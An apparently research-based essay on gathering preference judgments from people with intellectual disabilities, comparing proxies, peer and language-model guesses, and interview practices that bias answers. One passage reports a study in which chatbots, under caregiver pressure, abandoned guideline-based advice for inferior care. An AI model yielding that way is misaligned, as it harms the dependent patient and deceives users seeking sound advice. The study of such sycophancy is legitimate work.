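Even these figures overstate how well proxies know patients' preferences, because agreement is easy when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their proxies considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. The proxies predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but kappa was only 0.18. Almost everybody wanted the drug, so a proxy could do well by saying yes without knowing anything about the patient. Only one of the five patients who did not want it had a proxy who predicted the refusal. Patients were more divided about joining a particular type of clinical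 trial, and on that question kappa fell to −0.02, no better than guessing.

Relying on proxies is a serious problem for anyone who collects data from supported annotators to learn where they differ from other people, because proxies may be most accurate about the preferences that the annotator shares with everyone else. The developer could have learned those preferences more cheaply elsewhere.

Proxies are also overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland how important their partner considered 11 aspects of the end of life, such as staying mentally alert or choosing where to die. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but on average they chose their partner's exact answer from four options on 5.1 items. They correctly judged whether the partner considered something important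 or unimportant on 8.6 items, but some of those were easy, since over 90% of respondents rated being able to communicate as important. Those who felt sure were right somewhat more often, but a proxy's confidence is not enough to establish what the person wants.

Evidence conflicts on whether proxies predict better after talking to the person about their preferences. Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussing the patient's wishes did not help, while Clayton and colleagues list five articles in which conversations or other planning did. In one small experiment that Clayton and colleagues include, all eight proxies who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. With only 14 pairs, the experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a proxy should at least see the actual outputs, rather than just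 answer an abstract question such as whether the person would prefer a short reply or a friendly one.

When proxies are wrong, they have often substituted their own wishes for the other person's. Meier and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found this. In the interviews reported in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, partners believed they should follow the other person's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some errors also seemed to come from a different attitude to risk rather than a mistaken idea of what the partner wanted.

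Errors of this size would make preferences look weaker in training data. Suppose that 73 in 100 annotators would choose reply A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. If their proxies are right 70% of the time, whichever reply the annotator would have chosen, about 59 in 100 proxies will choose A, and the gap will shrink to less than 0.4. Most proxies still choose A, but the developer needs several times as many pairs to be sure that A is preferred.

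The calculation assumes random errors, but proxies who project their own taste would make errors that lean toward that taste. The 70% figure from the medical studies also may not apply to chatbot replies, where proxies could be more or less accurate. Couples seldom discuss sentence length, but a daughter who reads her father's letters to him every week has often seen what confuses him.

### Letting the person choose instead

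People with profound disabilities may have no speech and understand few words, so researchers in behavior analysis learned what each person liked by offering real objects and watching what the person did.

In 1988 Green and colleagues compared staff opinion with observed behavior for seven people with profound disabilities. Staff ranked a set of items by how much they thought each person liked them. The researchers then presented the items one at a time, over many trials, and recorded whether the person approached or avoided them. The two rankings did not match. To find out which was right, the team used the items as rewards. Items that staff favored worked only if the person had also approached them consistently in the trials.

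Showing items singly has a weakness, because some people reach for nearly everything. Fisher and colleagues addressed this in 1992 by offering items in pairs. Their procedure is the nearest thing to a preference pair that needs no language:

1. The tester collects 16 items, such as snacks, toys, lights and sources of music.
2. The tester places two of them in front of the person, a short distance apart.
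3. If the person approaches one within five seconds, they get to have it for five seconds, and the tester takes the other away. The tester blocks any attempt to take both.
4. If the person approaches neither, the tester lets them try each item briefly and then offers the pair again. If nothing happens this time, the tester moves on.
5. The trials continue until every item has met every other item once, which takes 120 trials. The share of trials in which the person chose an item gives its rank.

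The paired trials separated the favorites from the rest more sharply than single presentations did, and they better predicted what the four participants would work to obtain. That counts against having annotators label one text at a time. Pairing does not remove position bias, so the tester still has to vary the side each item appears on.

The method works because the person can experience each option within seconds and get the chosen one immediately. It could be used to compare two pictures, synthetic voices, pieces of music or speeds of speech, but not two explanations of how to cancel an appointment, at least for someone who doesn't follow them. Reaching for an option also shows only what the person wants at that moment, not whether they think an image is inaccurate or a reply is unfair. Where the method fits, staff opinion is best used to decide which items to include in the trials.

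### Two different questions for a proxy

The questions "Which reply is better for him?" and "Which reply would he choose?" can have different answers. The clearest evidence comes from the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), a questionnaire that English authorities use to assess whether care services meet people's needs. Its proxy version asks the proxy to answer each question twice, once under "My opinion" and once with what the proxy believes the person thinks.

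Carers proposed this format themselves. A paid carer told Caiels and colleagues about a man who would empty a supermarket of caramel bars and Dr Pepper if she let him. She considered his diet adequate because she restricted it, but he would probably say that he did not get the food he wanted. With only one box, she would have had to choose between her answer and his, and nobody reading the form could have told whose it was.

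The 313 carers in the survey by Silarova and colleagues filled in both sets. The table gives the share who chose the best of the four possible answers.

| Area of life | Carer's own opinion | What the carer thinks the person thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal cleanliness | 42% | 71% |
| Cleanliness of the home | 61% | 75% |
| Food and drink | 63% | 68% |
| Personal safety | 58% | 58% |
| Social contact | 14% | 21% |
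| Spending time as they like | 8% | 14% |
| Control over daily life | 13% | 21% |
| Dignity | 29% | 21% |

The same carers, on the same form, rated personal cleanliness very differently depending on whether they gave their own view or answered as the person. The difference disappeared for safety and reversed for dignity, where carers thought the person would see things more bleakly than they did, so no fixed correction could convert one set of answers into the other. *Exploratory factor analysis and Rasch analysis to assess the structural validity*, a study of care-home staff using the same questionnaire, also found that answers depended on the perspective staff took. The eight answers formed a single scale, as they do in the original questionnaire, when staff answered as the resident, but split into two clusters when staff gave their own opinion.

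It is less certain that the second instruction, to answer as the person would, brings proxies closer to the person's own answers. Hutchinson and colleagues gave relatives both versions and compared each with the residents' own answers. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if the ratings scatter or one side rates lower, was 0.51 for the relatives' own opinions and 0.56 when they answered as the resident. With 63 pairs, that difference could easily be chance. The relatives' average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.64 when they tried to answer as the resident, which put it slightly further from the residents' average. Relatives also always gave their own opinion first, which may have anchored their later answers. Berástegui and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the second instruction helped, so it probably has a small advantage.

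For preference data, the stronger reason to ask proxies what the annotator would prefer is that the dataset is supposed to contain the annotator's preference. A proxy who gives a personal opinion about what is good for the annotator has become an annotator, and the record should name that person as the source. Asking for both the prediction and the proxy's own opinion takes a few extra seconds per pair. It also lets the proxy record a view that would otherwise influence the annotator's answer, and it shows the developer on which pairs the two answers differ.

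Instructions do not remove a motive to answer falsely. Paid carers told Caiels and colleagues that a bad rating might get them reprimanded or even dismissed, and some unpaid carers thought others might exaggerate needs to get more help. Comparing two chatbot replies seldom carries such stakes, but it could if a care provider wants to buy the product or if one of the replies concerns the quality of care.

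### People who never answer for themselves

Every accuracy figure above comes from people who could answer for themselves. Proxies seem most necessary for people who can't, but then there is nothing to compare the proxy's answer with. Silarova and colleagues recruited carers only if the person with dementia could not complete a questionnaire even with help. They found that the two instructions produce different answers, but could not tell from their data which answers are right.

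Caiels and colleagues warn that results from people who can self-report may not extend to those who can't, and the error could go in either direction. A father whose daughter has never spoken has had no conversations with her to learn from, but he may have spent thirty years learning to read her face. Existing surveys do not help, because proxies mostly answer for people with more severe disabilities. *Proxy respondents and quality of life*, a paper from 2000, says this confounds the source of the information with the person's characteristics. If the proxy-reported answers in a survey look unhappier, the proxies may be too gloomy or the people may really be worse off.

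A second proxy offers only a partial check. If a sister and a care worker disagree about a man's preference, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also agree and both be wrong, perhaps because one of them told the other what he prefers.

A proxy can also report behavior without interpreting it. According to *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the American and European medicines regulators distinguish proxies, who answer as if they were the patient, from observers, who report what they have seen. "She pushed the tablet away during the second voice" is an observer's report, and it is true even if she pushed it away because she was thirsty. A developer can store it as a note, but converting it to "first voice chosen, second rejected" would add an unchecked claim.

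### When to accept a proxy's answer

Many US states use the National Core Indicators survey to learn how adults fare in their developmental disability services. One section of the interview covers feelings and satisfaction, such as whether someone likes their home, and only the person receiving services may answer it. Another section covers more concrete matters, such as how often someone goes out to shop. A proxy who knows the person well may answer that section if necessary.

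The rule is generous to proxies in the second section, given how unevenly they perform even on observable matters, but its division between the two sections is sensible. By the same logic, a preference judgment belongs in the first section. A proxy can tell a developer which language an annotator reads, whether he needs glasses, what time of day suits him and which topics upset him. Only the annotator should choose between two replies, and if he doesn't, the answer should be left blank.

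Caiels and colleagues point out that refusing proxies can exclude the people with the greatest communication difficulties, while accepting them too readily silences people who could have answered. Trying the person first reduces both risks, and more people succeed than their carers might expect. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* describes a study of 61 deaf people with mild to profound intellectual disabilities. Using an adapted interview in sign language, researchers obtained self-reports from 44 people with mild or moderate disabilities twice, six months apart, and the two sets of answers were sufficiently consistent. In *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life*, a study of English care homes, residents also answered one overall question themselves if they could. Staff ticked a box to show whether someone had read the question aloud, translated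 it, talked it through or answered for them.

If a developer wants to use proxies for annotators who can answer only sometimes, a trial run can test a particular proxy. The annotator and the proxy judge the same 50 or so pairs in separate rooms, and the annotator judges some of them twice. If the annotator's own answers vary as much as those of most adults in HF4ATS, no proxy can match them, and the trial can't be used to judge the proxy. If they are stable, the developer can look at kappa and at the direction of the disagreements. With 50 pairs, an observed agreement of 70% could reflect a true figure anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. This rough estimate is enough to rule out a proxy who is guessing badly, but not to certify one as a substitute.

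The trial is impossible for someone who has never been able to answer. A relative's choices may still be worth collecting as that relative's view, for example to find replies that families consider patronizing or unsafe. They should go into a separate file under the relative's role, so that nobody mistakes them for the preferences of the person with the disability.

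## Other annotators and language models speaking for a group

A relative or care worker at least knows the person whose answer is missing. A developer who cannot find enough supported annotators may choose a cheaper option and ask strangers, or a language model, how members of that person's group would answer. Researchers call it vicarious annotation when human annotators label an item as they think members of another group would. Asking about the group treats the man in the staffed home only as "an adult with an intellectual disability" and ignores anything that sets him apart from other such adults.

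Most tests of this method use offensive comments rather than helpful replies, and study groups that differ in politics or gender rather than disability. They are still informative because members of each group also gave their own answers.

### Guessing what another group finds offensive

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news. About 20 people labeled each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each person said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive each of the other two groups would find it. The team then compared the majority guess about a group with that group's own majority answer.

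The table gives the kappas. It also shows how well the guessers' *own* opinions matched the other group's, which is the match a developer would get without asking anyone to guess.

| Who guessed about whom | General comments: guess | General comments: own opinion | Abortion: guess | Abortion: own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans about Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents about Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
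| Democrats about Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents about Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Republicans about Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Democrats about Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

On general political comments, guessing added almost nothing. On abortion, all six sets of guesses did worse than the guessers' own opinions. Republicans and Independents agreed with each other fairly often there, but seem to have imagined differences that did not exist. (On comments about guns, no two groups agreed beyond chance even in their own opinions, so the guesses had little to match.)

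The most worrying result, which is not in the table, is that Independents and Republicans agreed with each other at 0.57 about which abortion comments Democrats would find offensive, yet neither group predicted what Democrats actually said better than chance. Two care workers could likewise agree that residents like cheerful replies and both be wrong.

Disagreement within the groups partly explains the guessers' errors. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* and found that members of each political group hardly agreed among themselves (alpha between 0.14 and 0.21). Another half-dozen Democrats might well have produced a different majority, which made the majority hard to predict. They also measured agreement between the majority guess about a group and the group's own majority, using alpha instead of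 kappa, and found values from 0.25 to 0.35.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can effectively approximate the views of Democrats and Republicans when money is short, but the figure for Independents is about 0.35 in both cases, which seems too low to support that. They also warn that most people may not notice an insult aimed at a marginal group. Most people could also fail to notice when a reply patronizes disabled readers.

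Another adult with an intellectual disability might guess an annotator's answer better than a stranger would. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) offers a little support for this. It compared annotators' labels with the emotions that writers reported themselves. Annotators from the writer's own demographic group caught more of those emotions than outsiders did, but their labels were no more precise. Even if a peer does guess better, the data would still record the peer's answer instead of the annotator's.

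### Estimating a percentage instead

Members of a group rarely all agree, so a single guessed label is a crude way to represent their views. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 258 people to estimate what percentage of women, or of men, would call a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 women and 50 men per comment.

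Asking members of the group directly usually gave a better estimate than asking outsiders to guess, when both cost the same. The guesses varied less from person to person but were more biased. When group members cost more to reach and the budget was small, outsiders' guesses could do better. The best estimates combined many cheap guesses with a few direct answers to correct the bias.

Developers need a few direct answers from supported annotators to correct the guesses that other annotators or language models make about them. A developer who skips the supported sessions because these annotators are expensive to reach won't have those answers.

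Language models can also make these estimates. Amin, Tian and colleagues reused the toxicity comments in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) and found that a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. They present this as a reason to treat models as more than a fallback.

It helps to work out how accurate that is. If a share p of a group would say yes, the average of k members' answers has an expected squared error of

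$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

For an evenly split group and four answers, this is 0.0625, a typical error of 25 percentage points. With fifteen annotators, the number in HF4ATS, the typical error would be about 13 points. More estimates from the same model help only a little, because it gives nearly the same answer each time and averaging does not remove its bias. The formula assumes that annotators report real opinions. If they guess on many pairs, as the HF4ATS annotators may have done, the guesses pull the result towards an even split and reduce the advantage of asking them.

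Amin and colleagues also found that the error of the model they tested grew as the group became more specific, and generally as it became rarer. People did better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ. German-speaking adults with intellectual disabilities are a specific group and probably a rare one in training data, so a model's estimates for them deserve little trust until someone checks them against real answers.

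Letting a model reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. The reasoning traces suggest that models stopped estimating how many people would call a comment toxic and started deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. Similarly, a model asked to estimate which text a reader will find easier could apply published rules for easy language instead. The developer would then be collecting the experts' opinion again, labeled as the readers' own.

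### A model in one person's place

When a project needs an individual's answer, a developer can prompt a model to reply as, say, a 78-year-old woman with mild dementia. The prompt gives only a category, so the model has to make up the rest. Amin and colleagues describe the evidence on such persona prompts as mixed. They suggest that simulating individuals is harder than estimating an average because it requires the full spread of opinion within the group. A thousand simulated women with dementia may differ from one another, but one model generates them all from what it has learned about dementia, so the developer gets no information about readers that was not already in the model.

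A model might do better if it knew something about the particular person. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried this for advance care planning, in which people state their wishes for treatment in case they later cannot decide. Fifteen adults aged 41 to 68 told a system built on GPT-4o what they valued and how much pain or cost they would accept to live longer. For each of five scenarios, such as incurable cancer, they then decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. After recording each choice, they saw the system's recommendation with its reasons and said whether it matched what they would want.

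Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those cases they had just chosen the opposite. The system matched their original choices in 56 cases (74.7%).

Even 74.7% overstates the system's ability to predict participants' choices. The system received each participant's answers from the previous round, and its recommendation matched the participant's previous choice in 57 of the 60 rounds after the first. Repeating the previous choice every time would have been right in 43 of those 60 rounds, and the system was right in 44. One participant said that it "just followed what I want".

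Sim and colleagues built the prototype to learn what people would want from such a tool, and a sample of 15 was reasonable for that. But the 86.7% should not be compared with the 68% accuracy of human surrogates, because the surrogates had to predict an answer, while these participants approved one after reading an argument for it.

The nine reversals matter more for preference data than the headline figure. The system's recommendation contradicted the participant's answer 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant then said the recommendation was what they would want. Sim and colleagues suggest that the system's reasoning helped participants reflect, and some may have changed their minds as a result. Others may have found it easier to agree with a fluent explanation than to defend their first answer. Asking the same question a week later, without the recommendation, would help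 distinguish between these possibilities.

Accepting a draft answer does not show that a person would have given that answer themselves. The difference is visible in this study only because participants chose before they saw the draft. If a facilitator asks a model to write what an annotator "probably means" and then reads it to him for approval, the facilitator will get a yes or a no, but no record of what the annotator would have said.

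Asking people whether they approve of a draft is also a poor way to find out what it leaves out. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants judged phrases that a human or AI annotator had marked as ableist, and learned only afterwards that one of the annotators drew on feedback from disabled people. Hiding the source was sensible, but participants rated only the sentences in which the annotator had found a problem, so their ratings could not show how many problems it had missed.

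### Suggestions shown before the answer

A model can also influence annotators who make every choice themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers that measured how much suggested labels changed subjective judgments. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers.

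| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score, using the annotators' labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The accuracy score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so it seemed to improve only because its suggestions influenced the people grading it. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions as text.

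Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, but they worked no faster and failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness does not explain the effect well. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent it.

Some of the shift may have been an improvement. With 20 themes to consider, a suggestion can remind someone of one they overlooked, but the experiment had no independently established correct answers to show how often that happened. A preference pair has only two options, so there is less to overlook and the effect could be smaller. But an annotator who finds the comparison hard has more reason to accept a suggested answer. Schroeder and colleagues tested neither preference pairs nor supported annotators, so their figures don't show which of these matters more.

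A highlighted answer works much like a leading question from an interviewer, but every annotator in the project can see highlights from the same model. This pushes their errors in the same direction, and it also makes the data look better because agreement rises. In HF4ATS, the near-zero agreement between annotators was a reason to doubt that the coordinator had steered them all towards the same kind of text. When annotators have seen a model's suggestions, high agreement may mean only that they all followed the model.

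Predictive text in a communication aid, a device that speaks or displays what its user selects, raises a similar problem. Suppose a woman selects letters with her eyes, taking several seconds for each. She wants to say that a reply is "too childish", but after "too" the aid suggests "long". Accepting "long" saves her perhaps half a minute and still conveys that she dislikes the reply. The crowdworkers could reject a suggestion with a click, but each rejection takes her time and effort, so she may accept words that are only roughly right. If the aid also learns from her past selections, it may keep suggesting the opinion she gave last week, much as the care-planning system repeated the previous round's choice.

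Turning prediction off is not an obvious remedy, because it could leave her too tired to finish. When she chooses between two replies, the aid can show two buttons that take equal effort to select. When she writes comments, it can log which words she spelled out and which she accepted from the predictions.

### Asking a model to check a proxy

A developer who distrusts a proxy's answers might ask a model whether they sound right for the person, but this would work only if the model did not defer to the proxy. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied a similar situation, in which a caregiver asks a model for advice about an older parent, a child or an animal.

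They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference materials, each with a recommended action and an inferior one. Another model played the caregiver for up to five turns. The caregiver asked neutrally in some conversations and wanted the inferior action in others, while the facts about the patient stayed the same. The main measure was how often a model that had given appropriate advice to the neutral question went on to give inappropriate advice.

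Stating the inferior wish raised that rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Most models gave appropriate advice at first but switched to inappropriate advice when the caregiver persisted. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases after one reply, 42.0% after two and 70.2% after five.

The team also rewrote 112 of the eldercare cases so that the older patient, rather than an adult child, stated the same wish. The increase was 35.4 points when the patient stated it and 33.4 points when the caregiver did, a difference that could easily be chance. The models therefore gave a relative's wish about as much weight as the patient's own. When a caregiver pressed for the inferior action, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of their first inappropriate replies. Even in conversations where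 the advice stayed appropriate, they did so in only 17.5% of final replies.

The true effect may be smaller. The conversations were simulated, and a model judged the advice. On a subset that two medical trainees also reviewed, the trainees' ratings showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 from the automatic judge. Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped only partly. In pediatric cases where caregivers stated the inferior wish and also pressed it, for instance with an emotional appeal, the instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 56.7% to 42.1%.

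Mishra and colleagues did not test preference judgments, but their results are a good reason not to ask a model, "His sister says he would prefer the longer reply. Is that plausible?" In the medical cases, models had a guideline to follow and still departed from it. No guideline covers which of two replies a particular man likes, so a model has even less basis for contradicting his sister.

It would be safer to have the model predict the man's choice without seeing his sister's, and then compare the two. But the model needs some description of him, and if his sister wrote it, her view of him will shape both answers. The model and his sister may also agree because they share a stereotype, as Republicans and Independents apparently did about Democrats. Agreement should therefore not count as confirmation. Disagreement is more useful because it shows the developer which pairs to ask him about.

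## How the wording and follow-up of a question shape the answer

Asking the annotator himself avoids the guesswork of proxies and models, but someone still has to word the question and decide what to do if he hesitates. The oldest worry about interviewing people with intellectual disabilities is acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Researchers who studied recordings of such interviews replied that the interviewers caused many of the yeses. If the habit belongs to the annotator, a developer has to find out who has it and discount their answers, whereas if it comes from the conversation, the developer has to change what the interviewers say.

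### Pairs of opposite questions

In 1981 Sigelman and colleagues looked for acquiescence by asking people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions. If someone says yes to both "Are you a man?" and "Are you a woman?", for instance, the obvious explanation is a habit of agreeing. They concluded that people with intellectual disabilities say yes when in doubt, and this became the standard view.

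Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, tested 115 adults in the American Midwest with three pairs of yes-no questions. Only 15% answered all three pairs without contradicting themselves. If everyone was equally likely to contradict themselves on any pair, that chance was about 47%, close to the 50% expected from coin tossing. The general public does this too, though less often. In a survey of Detroit residents, nearly 8% agreed with both of two contradictory statements, which the researchers attributed to deference towards middle-class interviewers.

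A count of contradictions does not show how many people acquiesced, because some people contradict themselves by answering no twice. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 30 say yes to both a question and its opposite, and 10 say no to both. People who guess should produce about as many double noes as double yeses, so guessing could account for 20 of the 40 contradictions and acquiescence for the other 20. Mishearing or misreading can also cause contradictions. As *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* points out, someone who misses the word "not" will contradict themselves even if they have no habit of agreeing.

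The errors also depend heavily on the question. Half of Rubin's sample tended to repeat the words they had just heard when the question was either-or or multiple choice. An annotator who did this when comparing two replies aloud would name whichever one the interviewer mentioned last. But one either-or question, "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied", produced no bias towards the last option, and a row of five faces produced the most accurate answers. Roberts and Abery add that negative wording, abstract ideas and questions about time or frequency cause particular difficulty.

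Anyone using opposite questions on a preference pair has to choose them carefully. "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" are opposites, but they are harder to follow than "Is A good?" and "Is B good?", so they will produce more of the confusion they are supposed to detect. The simpler questions are not opposites, because an annotator who says yes to both may like both replies.

### What the recordings show

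In *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, Rapley and Antaki (1996) examined quality-of-life interviews turn by turn. They argue that much apparent acquiescence is "pseudo-acquiescence", a reasonable response to an interviewer who has reworded the question or is still looking for an acceptable answer.

Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues (2010), in *Questioning the answer*, describe an example from Rapley's later work. A woman named Anne answers a survey question with "no", but the interviewer needs "never", "sometimes" or "usually". Anne holds to "no" when the interviewer tries "never?" and then "sometimes?". She switches to one of the official answers only when the interviewer adds "or usually". She may have given in, or she may have worked out that "no" did not count as an answer to this odd kind of question.

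In *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, a study of 29 adults in northern England, one man seems to contradict himself about his clothes, which staff choose every morning. When the interviewer asks if he is happy with that, he says he is quite happy, but when asked if he would rather pick his own, he says he would. The study suggests that he missed the words "with that" and meant he was happy in general. But he could also have understood both questions, since people can be content with one arrangement and still prefer another. An annotator may likewise be quite happy with reply B but prefer reply A, and an interviewer who asks only whether they are happy with B will not learn of that preference.

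Rapley and Antaki found that some respondents also resisted pressure to change their answers, and called this anti-acquiescence. In the English study, a woman gave a loud yes to four questions in a row about whether couples can hold hands, spend time together, cuddle and kiss. Her answers looked like acquiescence until the interviewer asked about sex, when she stopped smiling and said no. In a school meeting that Pilnick and colleagues recorded, a young man named Alec turned down the idea of making sandwiches and repeated that he wanted to join the police, although none of the adults had encouraged it.

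The transcripts show that interviewers can themselves produce a yes, but not how often they do, because this kind of research follows a few conversations closely and does not count cases across many. Improvised rewording also does not easily explain Rubin's results, which came from an experiment that varied the wording on purpose. But a fixed personal habit of agreeing would not explain why the format made such a large difference. Most plausibly, people say yes mainly when they have not understood or cannot decide, and interviewers create many of those moments and then accept the yes. If so, a developer should correct the questions before excluding any annotators.

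### Five ways to change the question

Care staff are often the obvious choice to run annotation sessions. *Shaping clients' answers* (Antaki, Young and Finlay, 2002) examines five interviews in which care staff used a 42-item questionnaire to ask clients what they thought of their services. The staff, who had no formal training in interviewing, departed from neutral questioning in the same ways as trained professionals in earlier recordings, and in some further ways of their own. This arguably prompted "better" answers, which is worrying when the interview is supposed to audit the service. Five interviews are too few to say how common this is, but they show that staff can raise scores without meaning to.

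The same habits could change a preference pair. In the pair about cancelling a doctor's appointment, reply A is short, reply B is long and warm, and the annotator would choose A on his own.

An interviewer asks an annotator which of two replies explains something better. He looks at both and says nothing, so the interviewer points to B and asks, "Is it this one?" He says yes. The interviewer has turned a choice into a yes-no question about one option, and his yes could mean that he prefers B, that he likes it or that he has heard the question. The follow-up is understandable, because yes-no questions do help people respond. In interviews with children and adults with intellectual disabilities, yes-no questions and choices among pictures drew appropriate answers more often than either-or questions did, and spoken multiple choice and open questions were generally harder still. Yes-no questions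 worked well for the woman who said yes four times. Her interviewer had deliberately split a list into separate questions so that she would not just pick the last item, and she could agree to as many as she liked, whereas a preference pair normally allows only one choice.

Another interviewer waits longer. The annotator says, "The doctor... the lady," and the interviewer offers, "You mean B, because it tells you what to say to the lady at the desk?" He agrees. *Conversational shaping* (Antaki, Finlay and Walton, 2007), a study of videos from an English residential home, shows a harmless and a risky form of this practice. In the harmless one, a resident mumbles something about glasses, a staff member suggests "where's my glasses", and the resident confirms it. The suggestion stays close to what he said, and he gets a reply to his question. In the risky one, a staff member asks the same resident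 if he wants to go to a club, and he mimes playing a guitar. The staff member says "Yep", gives a thumbs-up and treats the outing as agreed. The resident may well have wanted to go, but his mime didn't clearly mean yes or no. Similarly, "the lady" doesn't show that the annotator prefers B, since both replies may mention the receptionist.

Repeating the question is harder to spot as influence because the interviewer adds nothing. The annotator says "A", and the interviewer asks again, "So which one explains it better?" Antaki, Finlay and Walton note that equals normally repeat a question word for word only when the other person did not hear it. Otherwise, exact repeats typically come from teachers questioning pupils or lawyers questioning witnesses, and they imply that the first answer was wrong. An annotator who has spent years in classrooms therefore has good reason to switch to the other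 answer.

In one of eight meetings about young people leaving special school, Pilnick and colleagues recorded a teacher changing the question without telling the young woman who was answering, Sally. The teacher showed her some picture cards and asked what she wanted to do, naming painting as one possibility. Sally said painting. When the teacher then asked what she liked doing, she said painting again and pointed to it. Her answers were consistent, but the teacher kept asking because the questions were now about things she had already done at college, where she had not painted.

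Repeating a question distorts the results most when the interviewer does it only after certain answers. Suppose that 60 annotators in 100 would choose A and the rest B, and that one in five changes their answer whenever the interviewer asks again. An interviewer who asks everyone twice and keeps the second answer records 56 votes for A, which is noisier, but A still wins. An interviewer who asks again only after hearing "A" records 48, and B wins. The interviewer never argued for B, and a transcript of any single session might look like ordinary care to get the answer right.

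Interviewers can also lower the standard. Antaki (1999), in *Interviewing persons with a learning disability*, found them "sensitively" redesigning quality-of-life questions so that a high score required less. If the form asks, "Could you cancel the appointment using this reply?", a kind interviewer may add, "with someone helping you?" This makes reply B acceptable although the annotator could not use it alone. In a comparison, lowering the standard equally for both replies mostly produces ties, but interviewers tend to lower it for the harder reply because the annotator needs more help with it.

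The standard can also change without becoming lower. In another of the school meetings, the adults had been asking Alec what he liked. A teacher then asked what he was good at and suggested fencing. Alec indicated that he did not like it, but fencing stayed on the list of possible activities because he was "quite good at it". Similarly, a proud facilitator in an annotation session might hear the annotator read B aloud without a mistake and take that as a reason to record B.

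The last change happens when the helper sums up the answer. *To initiate repair or not* (Antaki, Chinn and colleagues, 2019) describes a gardening project where a staff member asks a man named Douglas what he thinks of someone new coming every Thursday. His reply is hard to make out on the video. The staff member asks if she can pass it on, then calls to someone off camera that Douglas says it will be okay. She knew how he talked and may have understood him, but nobody else can compare her version with his. The study also found that staff based their interpretations of unclear speech on rather little evidence. A helper who writes "He says B is friendlier" on an annotation form could be interpreting an unclear reply in the same way.

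Sometimes others sum up a person's answers after the person has left. After Alec left his meeting, a teacher cited his supposedly unreliable answers as a reason to keep open options he had refused, and his mother partly agreed. Sally's meeting ended similarly. An interviewer who completes the forms after the session can discount an annotator's choices in the same way, even with good intentions, and the annotator is not there to object.

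### Experiments on suggestion

Recordings show what interviewers do, but nobody knows what Alec would have said if asked a different question. In research on witnesses, by contrast, the researcher often knows what happened and can count the errors that a question causes.

Much of the research on how questions shape answers concerns children. The review *Conversational apprentices* (2006) concludes that children can be remarkably competent informants, but that how adults question them can strongly affect the amount and quality of what they report. For children and young people with intellectual disabilities describing abuse, *The quality of details when children and youths with intellectual disabilities* (2019) favors starting with an open invitation, such as "Tell me what happened." If that produces little, the interviewer can ask an open question about a particular detail, such as "Where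 were you?" *Witnesses with intellectual disabilities in court* found that lawyers questioned these witnesses almost exactly as they questioned others, and that those with intellectual disabilities agreed with leading questions more often.

The standard laboratory measure is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* describes step by step:

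1. The tester reads out a short story and asks the person to recall it.
2. About 50 minutes later, the tester asks 20 questions about it. Fifteen are misleading, for example because they offer a choice between two things that did not happen.
3. The tester says that the person has made some mistakes and should try to be more accurate, whatever the answers were.
4. The tester asks all 20 questions again.

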